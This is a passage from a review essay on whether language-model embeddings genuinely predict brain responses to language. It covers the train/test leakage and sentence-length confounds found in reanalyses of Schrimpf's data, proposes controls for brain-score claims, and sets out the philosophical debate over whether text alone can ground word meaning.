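In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) began their reanalysis with the split in step 1. Schrimpf's team had chosen the 20% at random from all sentences, so a passage about the accordion could have three sentences in the training set and one in the test set. This matters because brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Participants saw each passage three times, but its sentences always came one after another, so averaging the repetitions doesn't remove the similarity.

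In this invented example, a voxel responds to two passages of four sentences each, and the third sentence of each is in the test set:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 4 | Average of these | Sentence 3 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordion | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| Butterfly | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.5 |

A program can predict the brain response to a test sentence by averaging the responses to its neighbours from the same passage. It needs only the passage labels, and it gets both test sentences nearly right without any information about accordions or butterflies. Random splits almost always leave at least one neighbour in the training set, since the chance that all three are in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If the researcher instead keeps whole passages out of training, the program has no neighbours to average and no basis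 for a prediction.

Feghhi and colleagues built such a program. It gives each sentence a vector with a 1 for the sentence itself and smaller values for its neighbours in the same passage. For the second sentence of a passage, the vector might be (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), with zeros for every other passage. Although these vectors contain no information about the words, with random splits they predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both sets of Pereira's sentences.

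A larger follow-up with 45 language models, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of GPT2-XL's predictions these vectors account for. With random splits, the share was over 80% for Pereira's sentences, over 50% for the ECoG data and nearly 100% for the stories. Part of that share may still reflect language, because sentences in a passage are close in topic as well as in time, and random splits make it impossible to separate the effects of topic and timing.

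The leak also changes which layer looks best. In Pereira's data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers score best under random splits, but its middle layers score best under whole-passage splits. Across layers, the scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 for one set of sentences and −0.76 for the other. Picking a layer by its score on random splits is therefore likely to select one of the worst layers as measured by whole-passage splits.

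### Sentence length and position in untrained models

With whole-passage splits, Feghhi and colleagues could explain the success of untrained models with two features: the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage, from first to fourth. In the two sets of Pereira's sentences, these features accounted for 98% and 100% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Adding the model's vectors did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for the number of tests.

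An untrained network can encode sentence length and position by accident. A function in its first layer turns numbers centred on zero into numbers with a positive average, so when a researcher adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, a longer sentence gets a larger total. GPT2-XL also adds a vector for each position in the text. These vectors are random before training, but the same position always gets the same one, so the opening sentences of different passages share position vectors. Neither mechanism is a sign of brain-like processing. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words accounted for over 98% of what the untrained model predicted in all three datasets.

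### What a trained model adds

Trained GPT2-XL does contain more than length and position. To measure how much of its success simpler features account for, Feghhi and colleagues used variance partitioning and expressed the shared part as a percentage of what GPT2-XL predicts alone. For the 384 sentences, length, position and static word vectors together predict 0.0285 of the variance. Adding GPT2-XL raises this to 0.0362, so its own part is 0.0077. GPT2-XL alone predicts 0.0315, and 1 − 0.0077 / 0.0315 gives a shared percentage of 76%. The researchers calculated it separately for each person before averaging, which gives 81%. They added the features in stages:

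| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39% | 61% |
| With static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| With vectors for word senses | 86% | 92% |
| With vectors for sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The static vectors are averages of a transformer's contextual embeddings, but GloVe gave similar results (82% and 87%). The word-sense vectors distinguish, for example, the two meanings of *mouse*. To represent sentence structure, the researchers averaged GPT2-XL's vectors for 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words.

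Most of what GPT2-XL predicts here therefore doesn't depend on context. It could still reflect what words mean, since static vectors such as GloVe contain that information. But Hadidi and colleagues found that two simpler features, position and the number of words, account for about 55% of what GloVe predicts in Pereira's data. Adding GloVe to those features significantly improved the prediction of only 7.6% of voxels.

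In the ECoG data, the position of a word in its sentence accounts for about 82% of what GPT2-XL predicts. This effect is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the team that recorded it attributed the rise to the construction of the sentence's meaning. For the stories, GPT2-XL predicts almost nothing beyond what position and the number of words already predict.

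### The link to next-word prediction

Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of Schrimpf's models with whole passages, sentences or stories held out. Models that predicted the next word better still had higher brain scores, but only when the comparison included the two static models, GloVe and word2vec, which scored lower than the contextual models. Among the 34 contextual models, each using its best extraction method, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

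The extraction method also affected which models scored higher. Schrimpf's team represented each sentence by the vector of its last token, which is a full stop. In a left-to-right model such as GPT2-XL, that vector can summarise the whole sentence, but in a bidirectional model such as BERT it may be a poor summary. With the last token, left-to-right models were significantly better than bidirectional models in 51% of comparisons. With the average or sum of all tokens, that share fell below 10%.

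These results don't extend to the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found random splits in only one. Studies with longer stories and more data often report a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The reanalysis may also put large models at a disadvantage because it has few sentences for fitting their long vectors.

Some later studies differ on whether a model's performance is linked to its match with brain data. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between language models' performance and their match with fMRI data. However, the participants were looking at photographs, so the result concerns visual meaning rather than how people process sentences. Yang and colleagues found no such link across the layers of BERT. They suggest that brain scores may mainly reflect word meanings that models and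 brains both represent.

### Changing the words or their order

Researchers can also test what a score depends on by altering the text that the model receives. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, did this with Pereira's 627 sentences, such as "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". They fitted the regression on GPT2-XL's vectors for the original sentences, then tested whether it could predict people's brain responses to those sentences from the model's vectors for altered versions.

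| Text given to GPT2-XL | Example | Correlation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As above | 0.35 | |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | "plants produce that pollen" | 0.32 | 8% |
| Reverse order | "pollen produce that plants local" | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | "conserve local plants produce pollen" | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns and pronouns only | "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen" | 0.21 | 42% |
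| Function words only | "in every to that" | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | "conserving regional vegetation" | 0.31 | 11% |
| Sentence from the same passage | About pesticides and honeybees | 0.31 | 13% |
| Sentence from the same topic | About artisanal honey | 0.11 | 68% |
| Random sentence | About mosquitos | 0.01 | 98% |

Reversing a sentence's word order lowers the brain score less than keeping only its nouns does, and removing the content words nearly eliminates the score. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the score depends mainly on word meanings rather than grammar.

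But they used random splits, and the table shows signs of a leak. A sentence about pesticides from the same passage works almost as well as a paraphrase, while a sentence from a different passage about beekeeping does far worse. One would expect this if a vector mainly has to identify the passage. Part of the pattern arose because 54% of the sentences in the same-passage condition kept their own vector. This happened when a test set contained only one sentence from a passage, which left no other sentence to swap it with. Using two large test sets instead of five small ones reduced this share to 17%, and the main pattern remained.

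A leak could also exaggerate the importance of content words, because words like *beekeeper* and *pollen*, unlike *every* and *that*, identify a passage. But the whole-passage results of Feghhi and colleagues also suggest that word meaning matters more than sentence structure. Static word vectors raised the explained share by 29 to 42 percentage points, while vectors for sentence structure raised it by only 4 to 5. The conclusion about word meaning is therefore probably right for GPT2-XL and these sentences. Grammar may still matter a lot in the brain, since the slow fMRI signal may be a poor way to detect it.

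### Pictures and paraphrases of a sentence

If brain scores depended mainly on wording, a vector that captures a sentence's meaning but not its wording should predict brain activity poorly. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, tested this on three fMRI datasets, including Pereira's. In one test, they used a program to generate 100 pictures for each sentence. They extracted a vector from each picture with a vision model, averaged the vectors for each sentence, and used ridge regression to predict activity in the language cortex from the average.

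With one picture per sentence, the vision models scored lower than language models given the sentence itself. The vision models improved as the researchers averaged more pictures per sentence, and some overtook some of the language models. When the researchers started with the pictures that best matched the sentence, scores rose sharply, levelled off and then fell as poorer matches were added.

Saha and colleagues also had a language model write 70 paraphrases of each sentence. Averages over five or fewer paraphrases predicted brain activity less well than the original sentence did, but averages over more sometimes predicted it better. Predictions were best when the paraphrases added details a reader might assume, such as maple syrup for "I had a pancake". The researchers conclude that the language cortex represents meaning abstractly, independent of form, and more richly than language models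 do.

The picture results are good evidence that a model can get a decent score without the exact wording. They don't rule out a leak in Pereira's data, because pictures for two sentences about accordions will also look alike. But vision models also predicted responses to captions of separate photographs, which don't share passages that could cause a leak.

The claim that the brain's representations are richer has weaker support. Saha and colleagues took the language models' vectors from the second-to-last layer, although middle layers usually predict brain activity better. With vectors from a better layer, the original sentence might have predicted brain activity as well as the enriched paraphrases.

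### Models trained on proteins

Another objection is that any large transformer might predict brain activity, whatever its training data. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 text models with three protein models, which have a similar design and also learned to fill in missing items, but in amino acid sequences. On 243 of Pereira's sentences, the best text model scored 0.65, while the match disappeared for the protein models. The text models still matched the fMRI data after Parra compressed it to 50 components, so their match doesn't depend on the large number of voxels.

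Exposure to human language is one explanation for the difference, but the models probably also differ in vocabulary. A protein model's vocabulary isn't designed for English words, so the model may represent many different sentences in nearly the same way. An untrained language model at least gives every token its own vector. Comparing each text model with an untrained copy of itself would separate the effect of training from that of vocabulary. This comparison should also keep passages whole, because a text model can encode that two sentences are both about skiing and so benefit from a leak, while a protein model can't.

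Parra also removed word-position information from the text models, which lowered correlations by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters. But for left-to-right models, Parra averaged the vectors of all tokens, and an average of position vectors also depends on sentence length. The drop could therefore come partly from losing information about sentence length, which Feghhi's team found to be so predictive.

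### Stricter tests

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at modelling text, then tested them on more than 200 language tasks. These models did substantially worse than comparable models that predicted brain activity well. Some of the information that raises brain scores therefore seems useful for language tasks, though it could include simple features such as word position.

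*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required models to beat a series of controls on ECoG and other electrical and magnetic recordings. The controls included random vectors with the same pattern over time and genuine vectors shifted to the wrong moment. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. But only 35 of the 414 initial comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and measured activity, so in most cases there was no predictive success for the controls to explain. The controls are more useful than the result, which Jia does not treat as a general verdict on language models.

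The strength of the controls should also depend on the claim. Drawing on vision research, Höfling et al. (2026) argue in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that good prediction may be enough for a model used as a tool, but that claiming the model and brain compute in similar ways requires more evidence.

### Controls for a brain-score claim

Together, these studies suggest the following checks:

1. Keep whole passages or stories out of training. A model that contains only the timing of the stimuli should then score zero.
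2. Test length, position and the number of words per brain image first, and report what the embedding adds. In the joint regression, give these few features their own ridge penalty, so that the long embedding doesn't crowd them out.
3. Add static word vectors to the baseline before crediting context. When the items fall into categories, also try random vectors grouped by category, which did well on the 60 nouns.
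4. Score an untrained copy of the same model, and random vectors of the same length.
5. Try several extraction methods, at least the last token, the average and the sum. Choose the layer on data outside the test set.
6. Give the model altered text, such as shuffled words, a paraphrase or an unrelated sentence, and check that the score falls when the relevant information is missing.
7. Shift the embeddings in time against the recordings, which should remove the match.
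8. Confirm that the procedure can detect something known to be there, such as the response to the sound of speech or the similarity between two recordings of the same person.
9. Report the raw correlation and how the ceiling was estimated, as well as the normalised score.
10. Repeat the test with other people and other texts.
11. For a claim about shared computation, check whether the model matches the pattern of similarities and differences between brain regions, as another person's brain does.

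## Whether text statistics can amount to meaning: the arguments

Some researchers take a high brain score as a sign that a language model represents concepts as people do. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the inference needs further premises:

1. Vectors learned from text predict brain activity for words that the regression was not trained on.
2. They do so because they contain information about what the words mean.
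3. The brain uses this information when a person thinks about a concept.
4. The vectors relate concepts to one another as the brain does.
5. A system with the same information and the same relations between concepts has the concepts that people have.

*Conclusion:* the vectors represent concepts as people do.

The experiments since 2008 support the first premise well. The next three are also empirical, but each needs its own evidence. The last is a philosophical claim about what it takes to have a concept.

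### Other reasons for a good prediction

A regression can succeed because the vectors and the brain activity both follow a third variable, as they did with sentence length and position in Pereira's data. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes another case. Its method builds readable models of fMRI responses to stories and rewards anything that improves the prediction. One signal in the data followed the timing of the scan rather than the story, and position features alone could track it. After the researchers trimmed the data, the method still produced models that focus on meaning and predict as well as GPT-2 XL's embeddings, so the timing signal didn't account for all of the predictive success.

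Embeddings can also predict brain responses because both reflect the effort of reading. An unexpected word is harder to process, and a language model's hidden states contain information about how expected a word is. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used small sets of model features to separate signals related to difficulty from those related to content. Regions within the language network differed in their sensitivity to each. A vector for *ignominy* might predict the response in one region because the word is hard to process and in another because of what it means.

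*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) fitted encoding models to the brain responses of people who heard a story in one language, then compared the models' predictions with the average response of people who heard it in another. Predictions that carry over between languages can't depend on the sound or spelling of particular words, but they could still depend on the plot, since both groups reach the same moments of suspense.

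Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that how much a successful prediction shows depends on how different the test items are from the training items. Suppose a program learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog by the brain activity each causes. It should work on new responses to the same two photographs even with signals from the retina, because the two images differ. Testing it on photographs of other cats and dogs is a better way to find out whether a brain region separates the two categories.

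By this standard, the second premise has decent support. Pereira's decoder worked on sentences after training on single concepts, and encoding models have transferred from stories to films. But "information about what the words mean" can mean as little as a word's category. Category alone was enough for a good score on the 60 nouns, and knowing that a hammer is a tool is only a small part of knowing what a hammer is.

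### What the brain uses the information for

A system can contain information without using it. A laptop's case gets warmer as the processor works harder, so its temperature contains information about the processor, but no program needs to read it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas exclude such by-products by defining a pattern of brain activity as a representation only if it serves to convey information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. An encoding model tests whether the information is present, but not whether anything uses it.

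Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, show how misleading the results can be even with unlimited data. They invented a brain with four regions and specified how much each region affects a person's performance on a task. They then calculated what standard analyses would find:

| Region | True effect on performance | Encoding weight | Decoding weight | Decoding weight if M is not measured |
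|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| M | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| D | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Region D does not contribute to performance but has by far the largest encoding weight. Region T helps performance, but its encoding weight is negative. The decoding analysis identifies only M, and if the researcher does not measure M, the analysis gives C the wrong sign.

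Encoding models did better in a second example, correctly identifying how a stimulus affects every region. Studies of word vectors also examine the effects of a stimulus, since the experimenter presents a word and measures the response. They can show that the word *hammer* changes activity in a region. To find out whether that activity helps the person understand *hammer*, which is a question about the causes of behaviour, researchers would need to disrupt the region or study people with damage to it.

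The same limit applies to maps of meaning across the cortex. The encoding models in Huth (2016) predicted responses to a new ten-minute story well in many regions, and researchers use such models to map which areas respond to which kinds of meaning. Such a map links what the brain does to where it does it, but leaves out the steps by which the brain does it, which the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. For example, it doesn't explain how people work out what an *apartment dog* is, or why they think of a piano as heavy when they have to move one.

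Different theories may also predict the same map. Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2022), in *Semantic tiles or hub-and-spokes?*, consider whether maps made from stories and films are consistent with a theory in which a central hub ties together separate kinds of knowledge, such as visual and verbal. If they are, the maps can't be used to reject that theory.

Researchers who think that concepts consist of experience have the same problem. Conca and Tettamanti describe a major objection to these researchers' theories, that there is no compelling evidence that sensory and motor systems play a causal role in concepts. Activity in the motor cortex when someone reads *kick* could result from understanding the word without contributing to that understanding. The good results for experiential ratings therefore don't establish the third premise for ratings, just as a high brain score doesn't establish it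 for embeddings.

### Similar arrangements of different things

Testing the fourth premise, about relations between concepts, requires similarity analysis rather than regression. Several sets of vectors pass that test to some degree, but even if the match were perfect, the two systems could still be about different things.

If red, yellow, green and blue sit at equal distances around a circle, in that order, red is one step from yellow and blue, and two steps from green. Swapping red with green and yellow with blue leaves all the distances the same, so they can't determine whether *red* stands for the colour of blood or the colour of grass.

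Human concepts are less symmetrical than this circle, and there are thousands of them, so perhaps one arrangement would fit over another in only one way. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work that aligned the word vectors of different languages and translated between them without a list of matching words. This result weakens the objection, but it only links words to other words, and both sets of vectors could misrepresent grass in the same way.

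The brain studies use similarity analysis, which starts with the words and brain images already matched. A stricter test, which these studies haven't attempted, would withhold the matches and check whether the pattern of similarities is distinctive enough to recover them.

A concept also involves more than its similarity to other concepts. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, describe a map of mammals that psychologists made from similarity ratings in the 1970s. Its two main dimensions were size and how predatory the animal is. Distances on the map helped to predict how quickly people confirm that a bear is a mammal. But nobody could use the map to recognise a sheep in a drawing, because a drawing shows neither the animal's size nor how predatory it is. A similarity map can therefore be a good structural proxy for mammals and still lack the information people need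 to tell a sheep from a goat.

### The case that text is not enough

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry would send you to more symbols you don't understand. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as people have done with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would be impossible. The symbols would mean nothing to a system that had only the dictionary, even though they have meaning for its readers.

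Harnad's solution is to connect some words to the senses. He distinguishes between judging how alike two horses look and identifying an animal as a horse. Identifying a horse requires a detector for the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else they could be confused with. Once such detectors have given some words meaning, a person can learn other words from descriptions that use them.

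He was mainly criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors. An embedding is not the kind of symbol he had in mind, but a network trained only on text is in much the same position as the learner with the dictionary. The argument applies less clearly to models that also learn from images.

Piantadosi and Hill summarise a similar argument that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in 2020 with a story about an octopus. The octopus eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly. Knowing how to use the word *coconut* would not help it pick out a coconut, because it has never learned which objects the word refers to.

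Lake and Murphy's objection is broader, since identifying objects is only one of the things people do with word meanings. They list five:

| Use of a word's meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Describing what one sees, or understanding a description | Noticing that a knife is in the wrong place and saying so |
| Choosing words to suit a goal | Asking for a knife because the butter needs cutting |
| Responding to a request | Picking up a knife carefully when told to |
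| Combining concepts in new ways | Working out what an *apple train* might be |
| Changing one's beliefs | Learning that dolphins are mammals |

Word vectors capture similarity reasonably well, but they mix it with association. *Cat* appears with *bowl* in text, which doesn't tell anyone what a cat is or what it looks like. Someone who grabs their keys to open a taped box needs to know about edges, tape and purposes to see that keys can work as a knife there.

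Lake and Murphy ask for representations that would let a model describe the world if someone attached cameras or hands to it, but they don't require the model to have them. The models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2, are old, and systems that describe photographs and carry out written requests are now in everyday use, so some of the failures they found are out of date as claims about AI. Their objection is stronger against the vectors used in brain studies, because a researcher who extracts one vector for *knife* leaves out the rest of the network, which produces the descriptions and responds to the requests.

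### The case that text can be enough

Piantadosi and Hill reply that critics such as Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there is no such thing. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything the phrase could refer to. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or sell stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use scents. Roughly, all of these are things that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that it will be delivered. On this view, known as *conceptual role theory*, the meaning of *stamp* lies in its relations to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

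Logic provides a clearer example. A symbol means *and* if joining two statements with it gives a true statement when both are true and a false one otherwise. We can define the symbol this way without pointing to anything in the world.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. In their view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of *coconut*, such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. People similarly had only part of the meaning of *water* before they discovered its chemical composition. The disagreement with Harnad is therefore partly about whether meaning comes in degrees.

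Text could convey conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these roles from text to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity shapes. The psychologist Max Louwerse has similarly argued that language encodes perceptual regularities, so a learner can pick up some facts about how things look from how people talk about them.

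Colour is a good test because few things seem to depend more on the senses. In work that Piantadosi and Hill cite, a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour. In other work, language models needed only a few examples of words paired with real colours to match the rest. In the four-colour circle, two examples would be enough, because once *red* and *yellow* are matched to their colours, the distances leave only one place for *green* and one for *blue*.

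People born blind provide evidence for the same point. They can know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and they must have learned this from other people, mostly through language. The octopus argument also seems to imply that they have no concept of red because they can't pick out a red apple by sight, which would be an odd conclusion.

But blind people, unlike a text-only model, can touch, hear and move. They talk with people who respond to them, and they may understand similarities between colours by comparison with similarities between sounds or temperatures. Evidence from the brain needs the same caution. Rogers and Lambon Ralph cite a 2009 paper titled "Category-specific organization in the human brain does not require visual experience". If that is right, the organisation could still come from touch, hearing or inborn wiring rather than language. The colour evidence makes a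 good case that language can convey the relations within a sensory domain, but it doesn't show that language could do so for a learner with no senses at all.

Piantadosi and Hill also cite brain data, including Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 study, as a sign that the relations inside language models increasingly resemble human ones. The reanalysis of that study makes this evidence the weakest part of their case.

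A deeper problem with using brain scores as evidence for conceptual roles is that roles are much richer than similarities. A high similarity between *stamp* and *letter* doesn't record which of them someone sticks to the other, or why. Similarity analysis therefore tests only a small part of what the theory counts as meaning. The language model, which can complete a sentence about stamps correctly, may encode this relation even if the single vector that a researcher extracts for *stamp* doesn't. Someone who accepts conceptual role theory can consistently hold that a language model has part of the concept while its word vector does not.

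*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two further replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. For example, people who have never looked through a telescope can refer to the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that uses the name. Language models learn from what such a community has written, so they may be able to refer to things in much the same way. The argument depends on whether learning from a community's texts is enough to take part in its naming practices. The galaxy example doesn't settle that, because the people in it already belong to the community.

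Ellie Pavlick argues that if grounding is supposed to give representations a certain structure, researchers should look for that structure inside the models instead of relying on thought experiments. This is a sensible way to make progress, provided that the two sides first agree on what the structure would be, which they have not yet done. In the 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

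### Which disputes brain data could settle

The three senses of proxy help to separate questions that better scans could answer from those they could not:

| Question | Sense of proxy | Could brain data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the vectors predict responses to new concepts? | Predictive | Yes, with controls for simpler features |
| Do the vectors and the brain treat the same concepts as similar? | Structural | Yes, for the people and concepts tested |
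| Do the vectors carry the same information as human concepts, in the same form? | Content | In part, if experiments also show what the brain uses |
| Does a word have to be connected to things in the world to mean anything? | None | No |

Brain data can also help show whether people's knowledge includes patterns taken from language itself. Fu (2023) computed relations between words from language and found matching patterns in the brain that similarities in sensory and motor properties did not explain. The same computation on images of objects matched activity in the visual cortex when people named pictures. This is evidence that the brain tracks relations in language as well as in what people see. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) ask what distributional semantics is a model of. One possible answer is that it models only the part of human knowledge that consists of patterns taken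 from language, and more brain data could support or undermine this.

Researchers have measured gaps between human and model ratings of sensory and social features. These gaps matter more to the content question than another high brain score, because a brain score can stay high while the gaps remain.

The last question in the table would remain open even if the vectors reached the noise ceiling in every region, for every person and every concept. Harnad could accept that result and still point out that the person in the scanner has seen horses, while the vectors mean something only to the researchers who know which word each belongs to. Piantadosi and Hill could take the same result as strong evidence that the models have human-like concepts. They would disagree about the fifth premise even though both had read the scans correctly.

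A very poor result would be less neutral, because Piantadosi and Hill hold that we find out what a system means by examining how its internal states relate to one another. If those relations kept differing from the human ones, in good data and on tests that went beyond similarity, their claim that language models already share the foundation of human concepts would be in doubt. This would not show that Harnad is right about the senses, because a model can also fail to learn relations that are in the text.
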